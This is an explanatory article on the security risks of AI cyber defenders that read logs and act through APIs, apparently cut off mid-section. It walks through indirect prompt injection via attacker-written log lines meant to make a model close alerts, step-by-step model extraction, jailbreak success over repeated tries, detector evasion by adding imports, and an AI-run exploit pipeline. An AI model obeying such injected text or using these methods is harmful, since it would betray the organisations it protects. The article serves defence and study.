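# The risks of defending networks with AI that is reached through APIs

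## How AI is used in cyber defence and what APIs connect it to

Cyber defence is the work of detecting, investigating and stopping attacks on an organisation's computers. Many organisations now give part of that work to artificial intelligence (AI) programs, which judge whether a file is malicious, sort security alerts, investigate suspected break-ins and, in some cases, cut a computer off from the network. These programs read data and act on other systems through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are defined ways for one program to send requests to another. An AI defender, meaning a model together with the instructions, tools, data and permissions it has for cyber defence, uses several APIs to fetch logs, look up suspicious addresses, order a computer's isolation and, often, reach the model itself, which may run on another company's machines. Much of the risk lies in these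 connections, because attackers write some of the data that travels over them.

### The security operations centre and its tools

In a large organisation, the people who watch for attacks work in a security operations centre (SOC). *To SOC or not to SOC?*, an article by David S for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, lists its staff as analysts who sort events and alerts, engineers who look after the tools, managers, and sometimes specialists who study the attackers. Their most common specialised tool is the SIEM (security information and event management) system. Computers, websites and network devices keep logs, which record events such as who signed in, which page a visitor requested or which program started. A SIEM collects these logs in one place and applies rules and filters to them, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025).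 When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert for the security team to investigate.

Endpoint detection and response software (EDR) runs on individual laptops and servers and monitors what happens there. Some products also stop compromised processes and isolate suspect machines or accounts, according to TechTarget's *endpoint detection and response (EDR)*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion* lists EDR logs first among those to send to a SIEM, so the two tools usually work together.

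Automatic response does not depend on language models. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platforms follow fixed playbooks, which set an action for a given event, such as isolating the machine it came from. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a SOAR platform that acts against ordinary traffic can seriously disrupt an organisation's services, and advises getting the SIEM's alerts right before automating any response.

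Sorting alerts correctly is hard. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert-sorting by teams of AI agents, reports that there are often tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research that found false-positive rates near 99% and industry surveys that found rates of 40 to 45%. Some of that gap may come from differences in what people count as false. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", alerts in which a rule correctly spots a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate, such as an administrator testing the company's own servers. An analyst can identify these only by checking the local context. In this first sorting, known as tier-1 triage, the analyst either passes the alert up for deeper analysis or closes it, in which case it may never be checked again.

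### Classifiers and language models

A classifier takes in a fixed set of measurements and returns a score or a label, such as "malicious" or "harmless". For files, a standard research example is EMBER, a 2018 dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows program files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) lists the measurements, which include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs in it, statistics on its readable text (such as counts of web addresses and file paths) and the number of functions it imports from other software. The classifier learns which combinations of these numbers went with malware in its training data, and it never runs the program. A model built by EMBER's creators reportedly caught more than 92.99% of malware while mislabelling fewer than 0.1% of harmless files. At that rate, a company that scans a million harmless files could still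 get close to a thousand false alarms. A successor, *EMBER2024* (2025), covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and comes with 14 trained classifiers. Other classifiers score network traffic in much the same way, using measurements such as the length and volume of each connection.

In papers on malware detection, "API calls" are usually calls to the functions that Windows offers programs for tasks such as opening files and starting processes. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) lists imported functions of this kind among EMBER's features. These calls happen inside one computer, whereas the API calls that connect an AI defender to a SIEM or a model provider are requests from one system to another, normally over a network.

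Security analysts can use language models to interpret alerts, log extracts and suspicious emails. A model with access to tools can also look for more information. Microsoft's *Sentinel MCP application card* describes a ready-made connection of this kind between the company's Sentinel security data and AI applications, including ChatGPT and Claude. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools. The analyst asks a question in plain English, and the model uses the connection to fetch incidents, alerts and evidence or to run searches.

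How well language models triage alerts depends heavily on how people set them up. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs, including a staged attack, through a working SIEM. They tested five common ways of organising a model's investigation, in which the model started from a single alert and had to decide what else to look up. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%, although nobody was trying to fool the model. When their searches found nothing, four of the five setups dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, treating the lack of results as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers' own design adds an agent that challenges each proposed decision and a judge that requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts, compared with 8.5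 to 14.0% for the others. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about web-server errors.

### One alert, step by step

Suppose a company runs a public website and uses a hosted model, meaning one that a provider runs and customers reach over an API. An alert that starts with a web-server error could then take the following course.

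1. Someone outside the company points a scanning tool at the website and asks for hundreds of pages that may or may not exist. The web server answers most of the requests with an error and writes a line in its log for each one: the time, the sender's address, the page requested and the name that the visitor's software gave for itself. The sender chose the wording of the page request and of the software's name.
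2. A small program on the server forwards the log lines to the SIEM. *API call: web server to SIEM.*
3. A rule that looks for repeated errors from one source matches, and the SIEM raises an alert with the log lines attached. This happens inside the SIEM and needs no API call.
4. A coordinating program, which the company runs around the model, picks up the alert. *API call: coordinating program to SIEM.* It adds the company's instructions and a list of the tools available, and sends everything to the model. *API call: coordinating program to model provider.* Words that the attacker chose have now reached the model, and company data has left the company.
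5. The model cannot search anything by itself. It answers with a request for a search, say for whatever else the web server did in the same hour. The coordinating program runs the search and returns the results. *API calls: coordinating program to SIEM, then to model provider.* This loop can turn many times.
6. The records show that the web server started an unfamiliar program just after the scan. The model proposes isolating the server. An analyst approves, or the company has set things up so that nobody needs to, and the coordinating program sends the order. *API call: coordinating program to EDR.*

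Step 5 takes most of the labour when people do the work by hand. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) spent about fourteen months in a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. A typical investigation began with an outside address. The analyst checked its reputation, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, looked up which device held that machine's network address at the time, and then looked up the device's owner. Each lookup needed the answer from the one before, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

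The order in step 6 is very short. According to Microsoft's *Isolate machine*, a request to one such API specifies the computer, a comment and the type of isolation. The computer can then communicate only through a few permitted processes and with a few permitted destinations. Isolating the web server in the example would take the website offline.

### The input, action and supply sides

The connections in this example fail in different ways, depending on what they carry and where.

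The input side is the set of connections through which outsiders' queries or content reach the model. In this example, it runs from the web server's log through the SIEM to the model, and the risk is that an attacker deceives the model. The attacker might word the web requests so that the model classifies the scan as a routine test and recommends closing the alert. The equivalent attack on a file classifier, called evasion, is to change a malicious file until the classifier labels it harmless.

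Outsiders can reach an AI defender even if a careful company has given it no public endpoint (an address at which an API accepts requests). They cannot log in to the model, chat with it or send it a file, but they can cause an error on the company's public website with one request and no password. The server logs the request, the SIEM attaches the log line to an alert, and the coordinating program passes the alert to the model. Emails, file names and program code offer the same route. All of this is hostile evidence, material that an attacker wrote and that a defender must read to do the job, so closing the route completely would mean no longer looking at attacks.

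An outsider usually can't see the model's output. Someone who writes into a company's logs, for example, gets little feedback, though a sudden loss of access may show that the defender noticed. But an outsider who can submit files to a scanning service and see its verdicts has query access, and can keep adjusting a file until the verdict changes.

The action side consists of the connections through which the model queries or changes other systems: the searches in the SIEM and the isolation order to the EDR. The characteristic failure is a harmful action, such as isolating a healthy web server. The possible harm depends on the AI defender's authority, meaning what it is technically able to read, change or stop, regardless of its instructions. Banstola and colleagues gave very little authority to the assistant they built for the university's SOC. It could call only a fixed set of read-only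 functions, so a run that went wrong would waste an investigation but change nothing in the SOC's systems. This restriction protects the systems from the assistant, but less well from an intruder the assistant overlooks, since an analyst who trusts its mistaken report may close the ticket.

The supply side is the connection through which the defender uses a model run by another company. In the example, it fails when the alert arrives and no model answers. The provider may have an outage, the company may have used up its quota, or a guardrail (a provider's safeguard that blocks or refuses requests judged dangerous) may misclassify the attack code in the evidence as a request to attack someone. Confidential data also crosses this connection every time the model reads a log. An organisation can avoid most of these problems by running a model on its own machines, as Banstola and colleagues did.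 They stress that internal addresses, computer names and people's identities never left the university's network. However, their assistant still had to read the same tickets as a hosted model would, so running it locally did not reduce the risk on the input side.

### Prompt injection and ordinary API faults

A prompt injection is text in a language model's input that changes the model's behaviour against its operator's wishes, such as wording hidden in a web request that causes the model to close an alert. In direct prompt injection, attackers submit the text to the model themselves, for instance by typing it into a public chat window. In indirect prompt injection, they leave the text in a web page, email, file or log that the model later reads while working for someone else. Having no public endpoint prevents outsiders from injecting prompts directly into an AI defender, but does not protect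 it from indirect injection.

Prompt injection is possible because the coordinating program puts the company's instructions and the attacker's log lines into the same input. Providers can mark which part is which, but the model is only trained to follow those marks and can fail to do so. False evidence is a separate problem because it could mislead a human analyst just as well. For example, a scanner could give itself the name of a well-known legitimate service.

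An AI defender can go wrong in many ways that have nothing to do with AI. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), published by the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives a usable rule for identifying them. A weakness counts as an AI vulnerability if it exists only because of the AI, and in particular because of machine learning. It counts as a software vulnerability if it comes from the underlying software and would persist without the AI. By that rule, the following are ordinary API faults.

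| Fault | What it could mean for the company in the example | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Missing authentication | Anyone who finds the isolation API can take the website offline | Each request must carry a token that proves who sent it |
| Excessive permissions | A program that only has to read logs can also isolate computers | A separate permission for each kind of action |
| Leaked key | A stranger who finds the company's secret key for the model in published code can use up its quota | Secure storage and prompt replacement of keys |
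| No rate limit | A faulty loop can send isolation orders without end | A ceiling on calls per minute or hour |

Microsoft applies several of these controls to its isolation API. A caller needs a token and a specific permission named Machine.Isolate, and can make at most 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. These limits reduce the harm from an accident but don't prevent one, because many companies have no more than 1,500 computers and could have them all isolated within an hour. Rate limits also restrict defenders. In the Sentinel connection, Microsoft limits one AI tool, which assesses the risk of users and web addresses, to 200 runs an hour and 500 a day for each customer. A SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day could not run it on every alert, and an attacker might deliberately set off enough alerts to use up the limit. There is also a market for the access that leaked keys provide.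 *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that attackers steal access to paid AI services.

Faults specific to AI can remain even when all these controls work. They include evasion, prompt injection and model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model, or a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. In the alert example, the server logs the request correctly, the SIEM forwards it correctly and every call carries a valid token, but the model may still reach the conclusion the attacker wants. The two kinds of fault also make each other worse. An injection influences what the model tries to do, but the resulting harm depends on the permissions available. A misled model with read-only access will produce a wrong report, while one whose coordinating program holds Machine.Isolate can shut down a website.

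### Why defenders adopt AI anyway

Defenders use AI partly because of the number of alerts and partly because of the speed of attacks. The evidence on speed changed in the autumn of 2026. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published on 16 November, describes what Google's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. Two months earlier, the same group had seen no fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

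The analysts found the system, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed server, connected to several language models. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the code before and after to work out what was wrong, and organisations that have not yet installed the patch remain open to attack. exploit_agent makes this comparison continuously for widely used web software, drafts an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it, with no person involved. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the victims' data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name the group behind the system.

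Other cases show how quickly attackers can move. Riley reports that after two flaws in print-management software from the company PaperCut were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations, and the security company GreyNoise believes that its operators had used language models to build their exploits. In one network they gained administrator control of the whole domain within minutes. In another case, which ITPro describes in *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, a criminal used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in less than six hours. An alert that waits overnight in a queue is of little use against attacks this fast. Official guidance has also begun to take AI defence for granted.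 *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a December 2025 draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues from the US standards institute NIST, makes it one of three focus areas.

The case for speed has limits. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP, but most of them did not work. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the maker knows of them) in August 2026, against a monthly average of eight in 2025, but that figure does not show how many of them AI found. The automated frameworks also leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, judged that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures. exploit_agent's method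 works only on systems that have not installed a published patch, so installing patches sooner would make it less effective without giving any model access to the logs.

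## What theory says about models that attackers can query or write to

How much attackers can work out about a model depends on their access to it. With white-box access, they have the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers set during training), and can test their changes in private. Everyone has this access to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. With black-box access, attackers can only send inputs through an API and read the answers. An answer may include a probability, such as "malicious, 0.97". If it gives only the label "malicious", the attacker has label-only access. Someone who can only write to a company's logs usually has less access than any of these.

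### Extracting a detector from its answers

Model extraction is easiest against a detector that uses logistic regression. Such a detector multiplies each measurement of a file by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and converts the total, z, into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). An attacker who sees the exact probability can recover z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 queries are enough to find the d weights and the bias of a model with d measurements, provided the attacker chooses inputs so that none of the equations follows from the others.

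A hypothetical detector uses two measurements of a file, the number of suspicious functions it imports (x₁) and the kilobytes of ordinary readable text it contains (x₂). An attacker can work out the entire detector with three queries.

| x₁ | x₂ | Probability returned | z (rounded) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | The bias is −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.881 | 2 | The weight of x₁ is 2 − (−1) = 3 |
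| 0 | 1 | 0.047 | −3 | The weight of x₂ is −3 − (−1) = −2 |

The attacker now knows the detector's full formula, z = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1. A malicious file with two suspicious imports and no ordinary text has z = 5, which gives a 99% probability of being malicious. Adding three kilobytes of ordinary text would lower z to −1 and the probability to 27%, below a cut-off of 50%. The attacker can work this out without querying the detector, so there may be no failed attempts for the defender to notice.

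Tramèr and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained, some of them inside Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. Copying their two-class logistic-regression models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. A near-perfect copy of a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries. When the API returned only labels, an exact attack on the linear models needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many, because the attacker had to search for the points where the label flips. Copies made by a rougher method with 827 queries matched the originals on over 99% of inputs. Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than with labels alone. Hiding the probabilities therefore forces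 attackers to make more queries, though 2,050 is still not many.

These results assume that the attacker knows what kind of model they are attacking and can set each measurement freely. Setting measurements is harder for someone who submits a file to a scanning service, because the service computes them, perhaps by a secret method, and one change to the file can alter several of them. The researchers worked out how Amazon's service converted its inputs, but those inputs were table rows, which are much simpler than programs. They did not test ensembles, which combine the answers of many models, but suspected that attackers would get only coarse copies of them.

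Researchers have not settled how hard it is to extract a deep neural network when the attacker sees only its output labels. Work presented at Eurocrypt 2025 showed extraction in polynomial time, with effort that grows as a fixed power of the network's size rather than exponentially. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, argued that this does not always hold. A single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. They also proposed a way around this. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made label-only extraction several orders of magnitude faster, but on small networks.

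An attacker who only wants to get a file past a detector does not need an exact copy of the detector. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and others in which a substitute model that agreed with the target on about 80% of inputs was enough, because inputs that fooled the substitute very often fooled the target too.

### What a language model's outputs reveal

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It computes the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers, whose length is the model's hidden width, h. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed matrix with h columns, so every set of scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

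Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure the hidden width, h, from outside. An attacker sends many random prompts and puts the returned scores side by side in a table, with one column per answer. The table's rank, the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others, cannot exceed h. If the width were two, for example, the third column would be a weighted sum of the first two. The rank equals h as long as the prompts and the last layer use all h dimensions. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the rank stopped rising at 2,048, which is its true width. GPT-2 Small came out at 757 although its stated width is 768, and inspection showed that the model used only 757 dimensions.

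The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower chosen tokens with a "logit bias". The researchers could reconstruct the full list by pushing different tokens into the top five. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the widths of five of its models, and for less than $20 they recovered the entire last layer of two older ones. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak and estimated the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

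The practical harm was small. Carlini and colleagues recovered only one layer, up to a linear transformation, and saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the others. Knowing the model's width would also do little to help someone mislead an AI defender. If the defender uses a hosted model that anyone can rent, the attacker can rent it too and rehearse the attack on it. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that identifies which of 42 model versions is behind an application, with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. The attacker must be able to see the application's answers, which a company's internal alert-sorting system would not normally provide.

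OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the 2024 work. Carlini and colleagues say that removing the logit bias would stop the attack, and that forbidding its use together with log-probabilities would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Such restrictions do much less to stop someone copying what a model can do. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then tried to transfer that gain to a copy of the model as it was before this training. Training the copy on the top few scores transferred 12% of the gain, training it on all the scores transferred 56%, and training it on the model's written solutions transferred 96%. A provider can withhold scores, but it can't easily withhold the text, because that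 is what customers pay for.

This case was easy because it involved one narrow skill and the copy started from the same base model. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which imitations of larger models mostly picked up their style and rarely their knowledge or ability. Still, a company that sells a detector's verdicts over an API would be unwise to assume that nobody can approximate the detector.

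### Many tries at a small chance

An unreliable evasion method can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose that each variant of a malicious file has probability p of getting past a detector, independently of the others. If the attacker tries n variants, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Against a detector that stops 98% of variants (p = 0.02), the attacker's chance of success is about 51% after 35 tries and 87% after 100.

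Independence is a strong assumption, and real attempts often don't meet it. *LaCache* (2026), a paper on systems that store language models' answers for reuse, compares the formula with 20,000 simulated trials per setting and finds a close match. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because the simulation draws each attempt at random from a fixed pool, which makes the attempts independent by construction. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, independently generated variants and adaptive attacks all give different curves. A hundred files that differ only in a detail the detector ignores amount to a single try, with a 2% chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts, because p rises over successive attempts.

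Targets differ as well. If half of the detectors an attacker might face catch every variant and the other half miss 4%, the average miss rate is still 2%. But after 100 tries at each, the attacker would get past only 49% of the detectors, because repeated tries don't help against the first half.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of variation in a model of jailbreaks, prompts that make a language model comply with requests it should refuse. The model lets p vary between harmful requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still fail after n tries then shrinks roughly as n^−α, much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The exponent α is small when many requests almost never succeed. From 100 tries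 per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. One attack did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries can be wrong for a persistent attacker.

Anthropic's results for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar slowing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. Independent attempts would have given 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so the formula overestimates the risk here. Even so, the 4.7% rate alone greatly understates the risk from an attacker who can try many times.

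A rate limit leaves p unchanged and reduces the number of tries per day. At ten tries a day, the attacker with p = 0.02 needs ten days to reach 87%. The delay helps if the defender uses it to update the detector or notice the attacker. Suppose that each failed try gives the defender a 5% chance of recognising the attacker and shutting them out permanently. An attacker with unlimited patience would be practically certain to succeed eventually without that risk, but with it their chance of success falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%.

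It is hard to shut an attacker out permanently, though. Carlini and colleagues note that one attacker can open many accounts, so a provider would have to pool everybody's queries to enforce a limit, which would reduce privacy somewhat. Each query may also look ordinary on its own. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem because a signal too weak to see in one query can build up over many. Query limits also do little about hostile evidence, which the company has to examine anyway.

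### Rare attacks and false alarms

Nearly everything a detector examines is harmless, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alerts than true ones. Suppose a company records 1,000,000 events a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the detector classifies 99% of each kind of event correctly. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 10,000.

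Judging an alert by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson applied to intrusion detection in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports the same problem with its own detector, which looked for malicious use of ordinary system commands and produced far more false positives than expected. The paper advises against tuning the detector much more strictly, because it is better for analysts to sift extra alerts than to miss real attacks.

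*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites these false alarms as one reason to use systems that can look up context and reason about it. Suppose the company adds such an AI system as a second stage, and it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed |
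|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first detector | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 1 |
| After the second stage | about 94 | about 200 | 32% | about 6 |

A SOC that could never have read 10,098 alerts can read 294, but it will miss about five more attacks. The 2% figure is doubtful because it has to hold for the harmless events that the first detector flagged, which look most like attacks. A second stage that kept 2% of ordinary events in testing might keep 20% of these, leaving about 2,000 false alerts.

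It also matters whether the two error rates come from the same alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so a vendor could quote the detection rate from one setting and the false-positive rate from another. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) calls for both rates to come from the same detector, decision rule and test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alerts that are real, along with recall, the share of attacks caught. In the example, the second stage raises precision from 1% to 32% and lowers recall from 99% to 94%.

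These rates are averages over a set of test events, and attackers don't pick their events from that set. They look for the 1% that the detector misses and reuse it. If all 100 malicious events come from one attacker with a working variant, the detector catches none of them and still raises 9,999 false alerts. The attacker can also target the second stage through wording in the evidence. If that wording makes the second stage keep only 10% of the true alerts, analysts receive about 10 true alerts among 200 false ones, and the queue looks as manageable as before. Fixed tests can miss this kind of weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), two defences against prompt injection let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% once the researchers adapted their attacks to the defences.

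### Instructions and data in one stream

Databases have had a problem that resembles prompt injection. Many websites send their databases commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command, for example to make it return every customer's record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot, which fixes the command's structure, and then supplies the visitor's text. The database treats that text as a value to store or look up, even if it contains SQL.

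Language models have no equivalent. As Narisetty and colleagues explain, SQL has a grammar that lets a program separate commands from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, and an English sentence in a log can also be an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Marks around the data, extra training and filters for suspicious phrases can make attacks harder, but the model itself doesn't enforce the distinction they add between instructions and data. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

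Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that such models cannot guarantee perfect protection from within. A model of this kind turns the word "delete" into the same list of numbers whether it came from the company's instructions or from an attacker's log line. If trusted and untrusted origins are equally likely, the best possible method of guessing where a representation came from errs with probability ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations to 1 when the two distributions never overlap. Even a TV of 0.98 leaves an error rate of 1%. The untrusted text also feeds into the computation that decides whether to call a tool, and no finite training set can cover every way of encoding the same content.

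The proof is weakest where it relies on an overlap. The overlap is obvious for single words, but the model's later representations also reflect position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap in these without proving it. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee, so it could hold for a model that still resists nearly every attack in practice.

Another impossibility result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. According to *The Defense Trilemma* (2026), a wrapper cannot treat similar prompts similarly, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe at the same time. If it does the first two, it must leave at least one prompt exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe unaltered. The result does not apply to systems that may reject prompts. Rejection is reasonable for a chatbot, but a SOC that rejects suspicious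 log lines loses evidence unless it sends them to a person.

Even a perfect detector of instructions would not be enough to identify attacks, because the same instruction can be legitimate or hostile. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order to delete a particular file, which is routine if the user gave it and an attack if it came from a web page. Telling the two apart requires knowing which input led to the action, who wrote that input and whether the action serves the user's task. Similarly, "isolate this server" is a legitimate order when an analyst writes it in a ticket and an attack when it appears in a log.

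The main response is to accept that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions and to limit the harm it can do when that happens. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which someone without privileges tricks a privileged program into acting for them. Designers should assume that an attacker who controls the text can use every tool the model can use, and should restrict those tools with ordinary, predictable code. David C also repeats a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

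Several research systems put such restrictions into practice, and Narisetty and colleagues compare them. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from, and conventional code checks that record before any tool runs. FIDES similarly tracks labels for trusted and untrusted data. Progent checks each tool call against a set of rules and can work with an existing agent. In a standard test under attack, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an undefended system (77% compared with 84%) and used nearly three times as many tokens.

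It is less clear how well these systems withstand attackers who know about them. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence comes from fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made earlier defences look strong. Their own adaptive attack on Progent did no better than the standard ones, but they used one small model and one handwritten template. The labels can also be wrong from the start, because most of these systems trust whatever the user types. An analyst who pastes a suspicious email into the chat therefore marks the attacker's text as trusted.

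An AI defender routinely reads text written by attackers, so under the Willison–Bista rule it could almost never isolate a computer by itself. A company could have an analyst approve each isolation, or use fixed code to exclude critical machines, such as its web server. Either measure would limit the damage from a bad isolation order, but neither helps much when the attacker only wants the model to close an alert, which it has permission to do. The company can require a second check before an alert closes, but if the checker is another language model that reads the same log lines, the attacker can write text aimed at that model too.

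## Laboratory attacks on malware and intrusion detectors

Most evasion experiments follow the same design. Researchers train a detector or obtain a finished one, and choose the score above which it labels a file malicious. They collect malware that the detector catches at that setting, because malware it already misses doesn't need to be altered. They then alter each sample as an attacker would, with access to the whole model, its scores, only its labels, or nothing. Finally, they count how many altered samples the detector labels harmless and, in the more careful studies, check that these still work. The success rate depends on all of these choices, so a figure such as 99% is hard to interpret without knowing them.

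### Altered measurements and working programs

The easiest way to run such an experiment is to edit the feature vector, the list of measurements that the classifier receives, without changing the file. A real attacker has to build a working program that produces the edited list, and sometimes no such program exists. For example, an edited list could describe a file that contains more readable text than its total size allows. The same problem arises with network traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) shifts traffic measurements by up to 0.1 on a normalised scale and acknowledges that some of the altered measurements may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

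In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of change against two research detectors that judge a program by the sequence of Windows functions it calls while running. The attack only adds calls, because removing one could break the program. With full knowledge of the first detector, they found a harmless-looking sequence for at least 97% of 2,708 malware samples, adding 27 calls on average, compared with 202 for an earlier method. The detector's creators had reported 97% accuracy and 98% recall, which would imply a false-positive rate of about 4% on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

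Those were edited lists, but the researchers also altered the programs themselves and ran them again. Between 57% and 99% of these runs evaded the detector, depending on the settings. The 99% came from only 73 runs, of programs that offered few functions to add. The two largest tests, with 1,414 and 1,571 runs, gave 57% and 65%. One reason for the drop is that malware rarely behaves the same way twice. The state of the computer and the network changes the sequence of calls, so the added calls can end up in the wrong places. The researchers also compared recordings from before and after the change and found that 89% of the altered programs kept their original behaviour. They consider this a lower bound, since some of the differences may be ordinary variation.

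The researchers also tested transfer, in which the attacker prepares the malware against a substitute model and never queries the real target. Between 47% and 63% of the runs prepared against the first detector also evaded the second. However, the second detector could not reliably identify even the original malware at its recommended false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers therefore used settings with false-positive rates between 10% and 32.5%, which would give a company an unmanageable number of false alarms. The experiment shows that evasion can transfer between two differently built detectors, but not how often it would succeed against a detector that a company could use every day.

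### Adding imports to a file

Other detectors examine a file without running it. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked one that reads only the list of Windows functions a file imports. They trained the detector on part of a collection of 3,799 files, of which 678 were malware and the rest were ordinary software of five kinds, such as office or multimedia tools. Their attack finds the kind of ordinary software that a malicious file already resembles most and adds imports typical of that kind to the file.

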